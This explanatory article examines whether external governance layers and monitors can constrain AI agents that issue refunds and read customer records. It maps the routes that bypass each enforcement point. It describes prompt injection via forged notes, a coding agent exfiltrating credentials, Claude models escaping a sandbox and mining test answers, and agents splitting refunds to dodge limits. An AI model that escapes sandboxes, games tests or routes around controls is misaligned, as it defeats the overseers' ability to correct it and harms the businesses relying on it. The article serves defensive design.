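# Can an external governance layer constrain AI agents that already have access to payments and customer data?

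## What a governance layer is and what the agent can already do

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that carries out the actions the model proposes. Companies use agents to answer customers, issue refunds, pay suppliers and read customer records, so agents have access to money and personal data from the start. Many companies also add a governance layer, which is software outside the model that intercepts the agent's proposed actions and allows, changes, holds or refuses them. Similar controls have long existed elsewhere. An operating system stops one user's program from opening another user's files, and a bank stops a clerk from approving a payment above a set limit, whether or not the program or clerk behaves well. An AI agent differs because its language model reads free text from strangers and chooses its next action partly based on that text.

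How much a governance layer can prevent depends on the system around it. For example, a retailer's support agent might have three tools: one to look up customers, one to issue refunds and one to send email. A second version could also write and run short programs, such as one to reconcile a batch of orders. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) lists a similar case, retail customer service, among five demonstration scenarios for Microsoft's governance toolkit, with rules on refund fraud, payment data and escalation.

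### One refund, step by step

A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the $38 back. The message goes to the harness, the program that runs the model and carries out the actions it proposes. The harness sends the model the customer's message, the retailer's standing instructions and a description of each tool, all as text. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. This first call looks up the order. The harness runs it and returns the order record, and the model then proposes a refund of $38.

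At this point the model has only produced more text, and no money has moved. The harness reads that text and runs the refund function, which sends the payment service a request and a credential, a key or token that the service accepts as proof of permission. The payment service checks the credential, finds the original payment and starts returning the money to the card. The retailer's ledger records a refund. The harness returns the result to the model, which then proposes an email to tell the customer.

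Many harnesses call the refund function on a separate program, a tool server, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. In the sequence Microsoft describes in an April 2026 developer post, the harness receives a list of tools from the server, with names, descriptions and the format of each argument. The model chooses a tool based on those descriptions, the harness sends the request, and the server executes it. The protocol does not check beforehand whether this agent may run this tool with these arguments at this time. The payment service in the example checks whether the key is valid, but it does not check whether the agent may make the request either.

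### Where a layer can sit

An enforcement point is where the system applies the layer's decision. There are at least four possible places for one between the customer's message and the ledger. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) compared what a control can inspect at three of them in *guardscope*.

A layer inside the harness can read the tool's name, its arguments and the session's context. It can detect that the agent is about to refund $38 on a particular order and that the same customer received two refunds earlier in the conversation.

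A gateway sits on the network path between the harness and the tool servers. It reads the contents of every request that passes through it, but no others. As Toyoda and colleagues point out, a harness can also start tool servers on its own machine, and code that the agent runs can open network connections directly. Both routes bypass the gateway unless someone has set them up to go through it.

A layer in the operating system's kernel, the core that manages every program on the machine, observes far more of what the agent's processes do, including the programs that the code-running version starts. But it records this activity as low-level events, such as a process opening a file or contacting an address. It could show that a process connected to the payment service, but not whether the request was for $38 or $3,800. It also picks up events from unrelated programs.

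Controls could also sit in the payment service and the customer database, a position outside the designs that Toyoda and colleagues catalogued. The service could cap refunds per day, and the database could refuse to return card details. The payment service has the advantage that every refund reaches it, whichever route it took. But it doesn't have the history behind a request, so it can't check whether the kettle was cracked. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a similar problem with its own servers. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company put one control inside the agent's virtual machine instead because the server couldn't distinguish the agent's requests from any other client's.

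Designs can also combine positions. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) intercepts the tool call in the software that connects the harness to the model, then sends it to a separate service for a decision while the agent waits. It treats the model as untrusted throughout. The paper states that the system does not cover calls that code makes outside the connecting software.

### Why the prompt does not count, and who holds the key

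The retailer could write "never refund more than $100 without a manager" into the agent's standing instructions. This would be useful, but it would not be an external layer, because the rule works only if the model follows it. As Microsoft explains in its account of the toolkit's policy component, the instruction reaches the model in the same stream as user input, retrieved documents and tool results, any of which an attacker may have written. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material the agent reads, which the model then treats as an instruction. For example, a customer's message could include a paragraph that poses as a note from the refunds department and raises the limit.

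How often this works varies widely with the model and the attacker's patience. Microsoft tried 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, on an agent with only written safety instructions, and reports a violation rate of 26.67%. This was a small internal test by a company with an alternative to offer. Anthropic reports much better figures for Claude Opus 4.7, a model it has since superseded. On an outside benchmark for prompt injection, attackers succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and around 5–6% of the time with 100 attempts, adapting as they went. For a support inbox that anyone can write to, the second number seems more relevant because an attacker can easily send a hundred messages. Anthropic concludes that training and instructions shape what an agent tends to do but don't change what it is able to do.

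What the agent can do depends largely on its credentials, which the retailer has usually handed over before anyone installs the governance layer. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human*, a commentary on Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report, describes agents that accumulate access which companies rarely revoke. So it matters a lot where the payment key is kept.

Suppose the key is in a file on the machine where the agent runs. The plain support agent cannot read the file with its three tools, but the code-running version might be able to. A program with the key can request a refund directly from the payment service, so money could still go out even if a gateway blocked every refund the agent proposed. If only the gateway, or a tool server behind it, holds the key, the payment service will reject requests from a program that bypasses the gateway.

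An internal security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 illustrates the first arrangement. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt contained, among ordinary setup steps, an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude followed that instruction in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defenses had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic's answer is to keep credentials out of the agent's environment and to add egress control, which restricts the outside addresses a system may contact.

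Moving the key does not solve the whole problem, because the agent's job still requires it to ask for refunds. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) reports that Microsoft now offers permissions that last only as long as an approved task, but notes that an agent with suitable access can still meet a malicious instruction in a document. Microsoft makes a related point that conventional access control checks whether a credential may call a resource, regardless of what the agent has read in the meantime. The refund key therefore still works after the agent reads the forged note from the refunds department.

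### Causes of a bad refund, and possible responses

An agent might refund $380 for a $38 kettle for several reasons. It may make a mistake, such as misplacing a decimal point or believing a customer who lies about the price. It may follow an injected instruction. Or it may exceed its task in pursuit of a goal. For example, if the retailer tells it to close complaints quickly, it may discover that generous refunds close them. Anthropic has observed similar behavior in Claude models, which have escaped a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code) to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic also says that more capable models make fewer errors but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

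All of these causes can produce identical tool calls, and a rule such as "no refund above the price paid" blocks the call whatever the cause. The cause starts to matter after the refusal. An agent that misplaced a decimal point has no reason to look for another route. An attacker can reword the message and send it again. An agent trying to close the complaint might propose ten refunds of $38, each within the price paid, or, in the code-running version, search for the key. A test in which agents only make honest mistakes therefore overstates how well the layer will do against the other two causes.

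The layer can respond to a refund request in four ways. It can allow the refund, change it (cutting $380 to the $38 on the order), hold it until a person decides, or refuse it. Products use different terms for these responses. The system that Yuan and colleagues built returns allow, block or pending. While a call is pending, the agent stays suspended and the software checks for a reviewer's decision every two seconds, for up to five minutes. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, which documents the policy component of its toolkit, has five verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate and transform. "Warn" allows the refund but leaves a record.

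### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit as free, open-source software in April 2026. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) describes seven packages, including a central policy engine that intercepts every action before execution. The engine is deterministic, meaning that the same request under the same rules gets the same verdict. Microsoft says the engine decides in less than a tenth of a millisecond in 99% of cases. It also claims that the toolkit is the first to address all ten risks on a list for agentic applications from OWASP, an organization that catalogues software security risks.

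For the support agent, the toolkit would work roughly as follows. A scanner searches the refund tool's description for hidden instructions before the model receives it. When the model proposes a refund, the policy engine checks the tool's name and arguments against the retailer's rules. Another component inspects the tool server's response before it reaches the model. A log records each attempt and decision. Other packages give agents cryptographic identities and a trust score from 0 to 1,000 that drops after violations. The toolkit also has a switch to shut an agent down.

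The Agent Control Specification extends this to eight points, from the agent's startup to its shutdown, at which the harness can request a verdict. Microsoft's example is an email agent that must not write to anyone outside the company. A rule checks the recipient's address just before the send-email call and blocks the call if the address is external. The retailer could not use that rule because all its customers are external. It would need one that compares the address with the customer on the order, and the harness would have to supply that information.

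The toolkit can run as a gateway for MCP traffic, and Microsoft has published a version for that purpose. It can also run inside the harness, in the same process as the agent, which Siddique presents as an advantage because it needs no separate proxy. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes a rival design, treats the shared process as a weakness. Code that shares a process with the governance software can in principle get around it, so the paper concludes that the toolkit cannot rule out bypass, where an action takes effect without crossing the enforcement point. This objection has much less force for an agent that can only propose three kinds of tool call than for one that runs its own code. Still, Microsoft does not really dispute it. Its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, not operating-system isolation, and recommends containers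 and network restrictions underneath.

That document also lists other limitations. The toolkit does not detect injected instructions that have corrupted the model's reasoning, and it does not keep track of the credentials an agent holds or revoke them between tasks. It denies an action if an error occurs during evaluation, but if a developer installs it and forgets to load any rules, it allows everything by default, and the dashboard may still show the agent as governed. It also does not connect a series of individually permitted calls, so the ten $38 refunds would go through unless the retailer wrote a limit on the number of calls. Microsoft's accounts differ on one remedy, in which agents declare a plan and the toolkit checks each action against it. Siddique presents this as a working feature, while the list of limitations describes it as still being built. In his version, one setting for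 departures from the plan is a "soft block", which lowers the agent's trust score and raises an alert but lets the action proceed, so a refund would still go through.

### Three separate questions

Whether a layer like this constrains the support agent depends on three things that a retailer has to establish separately.

Ideally, every relevant action passes through the governance layer's enforcement point, with no other route to the same effect. Security engineers call this complete mediation. The three-tool agent may come close if the retailer has connected every tool correctly. Complete mediation is much harder to achieve for the version that runs code.

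A governance layer can check an action and still decide wrongly. Toyoda and colleagues use "checked" to mean only that an action crossed an enforcement point, and they warn that this does not make the decision right. Yuan and colleagues report that their system blocked all 48 attacks in a set they had assembled themselves. It also raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls, all ordinary database queries whose "or" condition resembled an attack. Rules of this sort match suspicious patterns, so they would not catch a $38 refund for a kettle that was never broken.

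The Agent Control Specification only returns a verdict, which takes effect only if the harness carries it out. Microsoft's audit log records what the agent attempted and what the layer decided, but doesn't confirm what happened next. In their experiments, Toyoda and colleagues accepted a refusal as real only when the operating system's records contained no trace of the action. For the retailer, the comparable record is the ledger. If a $380 refund appears there after the layer refused it, the money was paid out by another route.

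## Theory: what a check before execution can and cannot enforce

### The reference monitor

The idea of a check that no program can avoid dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defenses had kept outsiders away from the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's view that the harder threat was a user with legitimate access who could write programs to attack the operating system. An AI support agent with a key that lets it issue refunds is in roughly that position, even when nobody intends harm.

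The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, and the system must invoke it every time. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds to believe that it works in every case.

For the refund tool, "every time" includes refunds that a nightly script issues or that a tool server repeats after a network failure. Tamper-proof means the agent cannot edit the file that holds the $100 limit, which an agent that runs code might well be able to do if the file is on its own machine. The size requirement favors simple rules, such as a line of code that compares an amount with 100, which anyone can test. A second language model that judges whether a refund looks reasonable may catch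 things the comparison would miss, but nobody can test it completely.

Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but for input and output the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran without that restriction. The operating system was not an adequate monitor itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze and testers had already broken into it. A tool server can have the same flaw. The gateway checks the agent's request to the server, but the server then contacts the payment service with a key that works for any refund. If the server also offers an "adjust order" function that returns money, a limit set only on the refund function does not cover it.

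The panel did think that a query system could be secure on existing hardware if its builders were trustworthy and its users had only the query facilities and could not use them for general programming. Once users could write programs, the panel knew of no commercial system that it could certify. The three-tool agent differs from the version that runs code in nearly the same way. Anderson also warned against concluding much from failed break-in attempts, because a system's security is still unknown when testers find no way in. The same caution applies to the 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues' system blocked.

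Anderson's panel saw little chance of making a system secure by adding security afterwards, though it was considering operating systems in which the intruder's program and the checks shared one machine. The warning may also apply to governance layers, since companies add them to agents that already have their keys. A retailer that moves the payment key to a separate machine from the agent changes the design itself, which probably improves security more than any rule in the layer.

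### Complete mediation and least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of complete mediation, which requires every access to be checked, including during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. The principle therefore covers what the harness does with a pending refund when the governance layer crashes and restarts. They were also skeptical of reusing the results of earlier checks. Suppose the layer approves refunds on an order at 9:00 and reuses that approval to save time. If a manager freezes the account at 9:05, a refund at 9:10 still goes through, even though the approval is no longer valid. Researchers have since tested this kind of gap in agent systems.

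Least privilege means that each program has only the permissions its job requires. For the refund tool, this could be a key that can only return money to the original card, if the payment service offers one. The tool could not use that key to pay a new account or access payroll. A narrow key limits the damage on every route, including those that bypass the governance layer.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended that a system refuse by default and list what it permits. A mistake in that list usually blocks something legitimate and a customer complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions usually lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing. With no rules loaded, Microsoft's toolkit permits actions by default, which they advised against. They also favored mechanisms that need two keys, held by different people or programs. A manager's approval for refunds above $100 works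 as a second key only if the agent cannot supply it.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege had become a staple of information security, while complete mediation and simplicity had "failed to thrive". One likely reason is that a company can restrict its access keys one at a time, whereas complete mediation fails if the company forgets a single route.

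### The confused deputy

A check can run every time and still authorize the wrong action. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write files there. Users could also choose a file for debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

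Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that owned the directory, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. The refund tool can have the same problem. A customer gives an order number that belongs to someone else and asks for store credit on her own account. The key is valid, the agent may issue refunds and the amount is under $100, so every check passes. The customer has no authority over that order, but by supplying its number she gets the agent to use the retailer's authority on her behalf.

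Hardy explains why adding more rules about names went badly at Tymshare. The compiler couldn't block all writes outside the user's own directory, because users had good reasons to make them, and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one. The last time he wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen "ands" and "ors". His solution was a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and authorizes its use. In the retailer's case, a customer's login would produce a token for her own orders, and the refund tool would accept that token instead of an order number. No text in a message could then produce a refund on a stranger's order. A capability doesn't help with a customer who lies about her own kettle, since she has the right token for that order.

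### What a monitor can enforce by halting the agent

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a monitor could enforce if it were tamper-proof and nothing bypassed it. His monitor observes a program's steps one at a time and halts the program when the next step would break the rule. It has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with different inputs.

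This considerably restricts the rules a monitor can enforce. The monitor has to evaluate each execution separately. It can't allow a forbidden beginning that a later step might correct, because the program might stop before that step. It also has to reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, a rule is a safety property if every execution that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Schneider proved that a monitor of this type can enforce only safety properties.

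"No refund above $100" is a safety property, because once the agent has paid $380, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "Every valid claim eventually gets paid" is not, because however long a claim has gone unpaid, the agent might still pay it. Adding a 14-day deadline would make it a safety property, but the monitor still couldn't enforce it, because the deadline would pass even if the monitor halted the agent. Schneider makes the same point about a rule that limits how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource. So even an ideal monitor of this type can block improper refunds but can't ensure that the agent pays valid claims.

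### What holding and changing actions adds

Governance layers usually refuse an action and let the agent continue. Schneider found that letting the agent continue doesn't by itself enlarge the set of enforceable rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that the ability to hold and change actions does enlarge it. They modeled monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf.

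Suppose the retailer requires a written reason in the case file for every refund, and the agent tends to pay first and write the reason afterwards. The execution breaks the rule when the agent pays, then complies once the agent writes the reason. If a halting monitor lets the payment through, the agent may never write the reason. If the monitor halts the agent, it blocks an execution that would have complied. A layer that can hold actions withholds the refund until the agent writes the reason, then releases both, so no refund goes out without a reason.

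Changing a $380 refund to $38 also fits the model, since the layer suppresses one action and inserts another. Ligatti and colleagues require such a monitor to be sound, meaning that whatever it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of executions that already obeyed the rule. A layer that refuses every refund is sound, but it is useless because it also blocks the refunds that the rule allows.

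Ligatti and colleagues' model treats a program's sequence of intended actions as fixed. This fits an agent poorly, because an agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last one. If the layer holds a refund until the agent writes a reason, and the reason must include the confirmation number that the payment service issues after the refund, the agent and the layer will wait on each other indefinitely. Holding an action also works only before the money moves. Ligatti and colleagues note that later actions cannot undo a breach of an access rule.

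### A spending limit as a state machine

Rules about money suit this theory well. A limit of $100 per call needs no memory, since the layer only compares each amount with 100. Forty refunds of $95 therefore all pass, and the retailer has paid out $3,800. To prevent this, the layer has to record what the agent has already spent. Basin et al. (2012) count access rules that depend on history among those that Schneider's monitor can enforce. Schneider writes such rules as state machines with variables. A daily limit of $500 needs one variable, s, which starts at 0 and holds the total refunded so far today.

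| Event | Condition | New value of s |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of x dollars | 0 < x ≤ 100 and s + x ≤ 500 | s + x |
| A new day begins | none | 0 |
| Any other action | none | s |

If no row applies, the layer refuses the action. Five refunds of $95 bring s to 475. The layer would refuse a sixth because it would bring s to 570, but it would still allow a refund of $25. Requiring x to be above zero prevents a refund of minus $400 from freeing up most of the day's budget.

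This machine reads one request at a time, but real systems often handle several at once. Suppose s is 380 and two requests for $95 arrive together. Each check reads 380, computes 475 and passes, so the agent has refunded $570 that day. If each check then saves the sum it computed, the stored total is 475, and the agent can refund another $25. Each additional simultaneous request can add as much as $100.

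To prevent this, the layer has to reserve the budget atomically, checking the total and raising it in one indivisible step before the payment begins. One request reserves $95 and raises s to 475. The layer then checks the other request against 475 and rejects it. If the payment service rejects a refund, the layer can release the reservation. If the service doesn't answer, the layer should keep the reservation, since the money may have moved.

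### The bound on loss

With atomic reservation, the daily limit caps refunds at $500 per day, whether the cause is a mistake, an attack or an agent that approves refunds too readily to close complaints. If someone stops the agent after 14 days, the retailer will have paid out at most $7,000. The $100 limit per call would do little to limit the total on its own if the agent could keep calling.

The ceiling holds only if every refund passes through the counter and the agent can't reset it. A single counter also has to cover all of the retailer's agents, because ten agents with separate limits of $500 a day could pay out $70,000 in the same two weeks. The reset at midnight can also raise the total slightly. An agent can pay out $500 just before midnight and $500 just after, and a problem that starts at noon and lasts exactly 14 days touches 15 calendar days, which allows $7,500.

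Genuine refunds come out of the same $500. A retailer that pays $450 in genuine refunds on a busy day can't set the limit much lower, and an attacker who uses up the budget by 10 a.m. leaves no money for refunds that afternoon. Earlier detection doesn't have this drawback. If a nightly comparison of the ledger with the returned goods catches the problem on the first day, the maximum loss drops to $500. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this kind of reliance on detection to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet, which a thief can still break into but only by leaving visible damage.

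### Why a limit on records gives weaker protection

The same arithmetic works for customer records. A limit of 50 records a day allows at most 700 over 14 days, as long as the layer counts records and not calls, since one query can return thousands. But the retailer can't treat 700 records like $7,000. It may recover a mistaken refund or write it off, but nobody can take back an address once others have copied it. The harm from disclosure also varies by record, because a single one may hold the home address of someone in hiding.

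A copied customer record is also likely to take longer to detect than a refund, because a refund reduces the account balance while copying leaves the original unchanged. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the padlock strategy, which relies on a break-in leaving evidence, was rare in computer systems because a break-in usually causes no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo the traces.

A retailer would therefore like to control where the data goes after the agent has read it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "putting strings on information" and found only rare, incomplete attempts to do it. One system, ADEPT, gave every output file the highest security classification of any data that went into it.

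### Information flow is not a property of one execution

Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain in *Hyperproperties* why a monitor that observes one execution can't enforce this kind of control exactly. Suppose the retailer marks some accounts as suspected of fraud, and customers must not find out. The agent writes to a customer with a marked account: "Your refund will take five days." The sentence contains no secret, and it reveals nothing if the agent would have written the same thing to that customer without the mark. But if the agent would have written "two days", a customer who knows the usual wait can work out that the account is marked. The layer has access only to the email the agent wrote, so it can't determine which is the case.

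The formal version of this requirement is noninterference: secret inputs must not affect what an observer without clearance can see. For every execution with secret inputs, the system must also have one without them that looks the same to that observer. The rule therefore concerns the whole set of the system's possible executions, and Clarkson and Schneider call such rules hyperproperties.

A refusal can itself leak information. Ruling out more executions never breaks a safety property, so a retailer can add a second check without endangering the $100 limit. But it can break an information-flow policy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret bit does nothing the original couldn't do, yet it reveals the secret every time. Similarly, if a governance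 layer refuses refunds only on marked accounts, a customer who is refused can infer that their account is marked.

A layer can still enforce a stricter rule that implies the one the retailer wants. Schneider says that monitors said to prevent information flow work this way. His example of an enforceable rule is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. This rule would stop an agent from passing on what it read, but it would also stop most support work, since the agent has to read an order before it can answer the customer. A looser rule would let an agent that has opened a customer's record write only to that customer for the rest of the session. This would keep the agent from sending one customer's data to another, but it wouldn't hide the fraud mark from the customer it concerns. The lookup tool would have to leave the mark out of its results.

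Any rule of this kind also depends on its definition of sending. Schneider warns that some ways to send a message may be obvious and others "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and whoever writes the rule has to find them all. A refund's memo line can carry someone's address, and so can a note the agent saves for its next session. Researchers have since built and tested stricter rules of this kind for AI agents, which did somewhat less useful work under them.

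### Facts that the action does not contain

Two customers each ask for a $38 refund for a cracked kettle, but one of the kettles is intact. For each request, the agent looks up the order, proposes the refund and sends an email. The two executions are identical apart from names and order numbers. Schneider's monitor decides from the steps alone, so it must allow both refunds or stop both. A more capable checker helps only if it has other evidence of dishonesty, such as a customer's long history of claims for broken kettles.

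Similarly, the layer can't tell from a payment request whether a supplier's new bank details came from the supplier or a thief. It also can't tell from a refund request whether the person writing is the account holder. Anderson's panel left that problem outside its model, because the reference monitor assumes that the system has already identified its users correctly.

A retailer can sometimes turn the missing fact into an event that the layer can check. No monitor can enforce "refund only broken kettles", but it can enforce "refund only after a warehouse employee has recorded the returned kettle as broken", which is an ordinary safety property. An employee then has to inspect the kettle, and the retailer has to pay the return postage. For a $38 kettle, it may be cheaper to refund the occasional false claim.

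## Measurements of coverage: which actions pass through the layer

Schneider's results hold only for a monitor that nothing bypasses. Whether a governance layer meets that condition depends on how engineers have connected the agent's parts. Toyoda and colleagues found no earlier study that had measured this against an independent record. Their framework, guardscope, first predicts from a control's source code which kinds of action the control can check. It then runs a fixed set of actions on a working system and compares the control's log with what the kernel recorded.

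Each action gets the label "checked", "bypassed" or "prevented". "Prevented" means that something outside the control's policy, such as a network filter, blocked it. A $380 refund that the gateway wrongly approves still counts as checked, because it crossed an enforcement point. The same refund sent by a script straight to the payment service counts as bypassed if it arrives and as prevented if a filter blocks the connection. The filter doesn't evaluate the refund, so it would also stop a correct one for $38.

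### Fifteen routes from the agent to an effect

Toyoda and colleagues identified 15 routes by which actions take effect in existing harnesses. They compiled the list in discussion with two AI models, with each side proposing routes and reviewing the others' proposals, so the list may well be incomplete. The table shows their analysis for three positions.

| Route | Plain gateway | Harness permissions | Kernel |
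|---|---|---|---|
| Function inside the harness that changes only memory | bypassed | checked | bypassed |
| File or network operation that the harness process performs directly | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Program that starts and finishes within a tool call | bypassed | checked | checked |
| Direct network connection to something other than a tool server | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Request to a helper program on the same machine | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
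| Call to a tool server over HTTP, the web's standard protocol | checked | checked | checked |
| Call to a tool server on the same machine through a pipe | bypassed | checked | checked |
| Call to a tool server through another local channel | bypassed | checked | checked |
| Tool that itself calls a tool server | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Delegation to another agent | depends | depends | checked |
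| Job left with a scheduler or similar service | bypassed | bypassed | depends |
| Program that keeps running after the tool call ends | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Effect that the harness produces from the model's text without a tool call | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Protocol request other than a tool call, such as reading a stored document | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | bypassed | bypassed | checked |

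A plain gateway checks one of the 15 routes. The harness's own permission settings check five, and a control in the kernel could check 13. "Depends" means the outcome varies with the installation. For example, when the refund tool calls another tool server, the gateway checks that inner call only if the tool sends it through the gateway.

The analysis covers eight designs, including an agent with no control. Two of them extend the plain gateway. The first blocks direct outgoing connections, which prevents one route but leaves the number of checked routes at one. The second also sends local tool servers through the gateway, which raises the number of checked routes to three. A policy engine inside the harness and a combination of permission settings and a gateway both check the same five routes as the permission settings alone. Toyoda and colleagues mark two routes as "depends" for the gateway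 alone but as bypassed for the combination. The permission settings wouldn't switch the gateway off, so the combination may do slightly better than their count.

Without enforcement in the kernel, no combination of gateways and harness controls checks five kinds of action: operations that the harness process performs directly, requests to a helper program, jobs left with a scheduler, programs that keep running after the tool call ends, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. Some of these actions need a network connection, so a filter on outgoing traffic could still stop them. For example, a program still running after its tool call has to contact the payment service to issue a refund.

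Most of the systems Toyoda and colleagues classified have narrow coverage. Gateways formed the largest group, and very few systems worked in the kernel. Microsoft's toolkit fits all three gateway designs, so it checks one route or three depending on how the retailer installs it.

### Fifteen actions, replayed

The test runs used 15 fixed actions, but these covered only four of the 15 routes: calls to tool servers over HTTP, calls to tool servers through pipes, direct operations by the harness process, and direct network connections. A program, rather than a language model, fed the same actions to the harness each time, so every design faced identical behavior. Before each run, the program sent one action that the control had to refuse, and it started the test only after the refusal appeared in the log. Without this step, a control that was still loading would have looked like one with gaps.

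When Microsoft's toolkit ran as a plain gateway, it recorded decisions only for the HTTP tool calls. Adding the block on direct connections stopped both of the test's direct network actions, which the kernel record confirmed. With harness permissions plus the gateway, the controls checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included file writes, program starts, direct connections and access to credentials, took effect unchecked in every run. A company could therefore review every tool call and still have no decision on record when something on the agent's machine opens the file containing the payment key.

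*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) supplied the control for the kernel position. It attaches to hooks, which are points in the kernel where it can react when a process starts a program, opens a file or contacts an address. In the test it checked seven actions, allowing six and killing one program as it started. It missed the other eight, which were all seven tool calls and one network message of a kind it has no hook for. The figure of 13 routes is therefore what a kernel control could reach with a hook in every relevant place, and ActPlane had far fewer hooks. It also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

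Both designs left eight of the 15 actions unchecked, but mostly different ones. The harness and gateway checked the seven tool calls that ActPlane missed, and ActPlane checked seven of the eight actions that the harness and gateway missed. Based on these counts, running both designs together would leave only the one network message unchecked. Nobody ran the combination, but the calculation supports Toyoda and colleagues' advice to combine controls at different layers.

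The plain gateway gave the same results with two independently written harnesses, and most designs gave the same results on two types of processor. This is good evidence that the gaps come from where the control is placed. The evidence for the other 11 routes is weaker because it comes only from the analysis. Because the actions were scripted, the test shows that these routes exist but not how often agents take them. An agent that has only ever proposed refunds through its tool might go on doing so for years. An attacker, or an agent looking for a way around a refusal, has more reason to find another route, so even a frequency measured in ordinary use wouldn't show how much these routes matter.

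### Breadth of coverage and understanding of the action

The kernel covers far more routes than the gateway, but its records contain much less detail about each action. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes the same problem with network traffic. At the kernel level, installing a software package and sending stolen data to an attacker both appear as an encrypted connection to some address on the same port.

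How much this matters depends on the rules a company wants to enforce. Zheng and colleagues examined 64 popular software projects that include written instructions for coding agents, and extracted 1,361 rules. 17% concerned only the agent's reasoning or wording, such as an instruction to explain changes before making them. Checking another 38% required reading file contents. A further 29% could be checked from a single operating system event, such as a ban on deleting files in a certain directory. The remaining 16% depended on several events, as in "run the tests before committing".

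An operating-system control like ActPlane can therefore enforce 45% of the rules, the last two groups together. A check on tool calls can also enforce many of these rules when the violation is visible in the call, so fewer than 45% may need an operating-system control. The projects were all software projects. A retailer's rules would probably deal much more with amounts, recipients and order histories, which are hard to check from the kernel.

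Enforcing rules in the kernel has an advantage when an agent acts indirectly, such as through a script. Zheng and colleagues took 38 of the rules and generated five sequences of agent activity for each. Two sequences complied with the rule, and three broke it through a direct tool call, a script the agent had written earlier, or a file that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations. Three systems that worked on tool calls detected between 34% and 40%, and almost none of those made through harmless-looking files. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant sequences, though the other three systems did so more often. ActPlane's designers built this test themselves, and language models wrote the sequences and judged most of the outcomes.

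When ActPlane gave the agent only a generic refusal, without an explanation, it still detected 75% of the violations, but the agent then complied in only 31% of those cases. When the refusal stated which rule applied and what to do about it, the agent complied in 98%. Someone who relies on a kernel control would therefore want it to explain refusals, at least when the agent has made an honest mistake, but an attacker could use the same explanation to look for another route.

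On a separate set of 361 workplace tasks, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 without ActPlane. Using rules that a language model had written from each task's description, ActPlane stopped 78 of those 106 unsafe actions before they did harm. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe. The 28 unsafe actions it failed to stop in time included harmful messages, harmful file contents, and changes inside another service, such as an edit to a database. A refund is also a change of this last kind, so the kernel on the agent's machine can block the connection to the payment service but has no hook where that service updates its ledger.

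ActPlane added only 1.9% to the running time of a recorded agent workload with 32 rules active, and at most 8.4% to that of a much more demanding job with 100 rules. It can refuse an operation in advance or kill the process afterwards, but killing a process that has already sent a refund request may be too late to stop the refund.

### Checking system calls with a second model

AgentBouncer is meant to combine broad coverage with an understanding of each action. It suspends each relevant system call (a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file) before the kernel carries it out. It then checks the call against 60 standing rules, which permit routine operations, and against its earlier decisions in the same task. If these don't settle whether to allow the call, AgentBouncer uses a language model to assess whether the operation is necessary for the task and whether it is safe,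 given the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason. It also forces all network connections through a proxy that decrypts web requests, so that the model can assess the full address and the contents.

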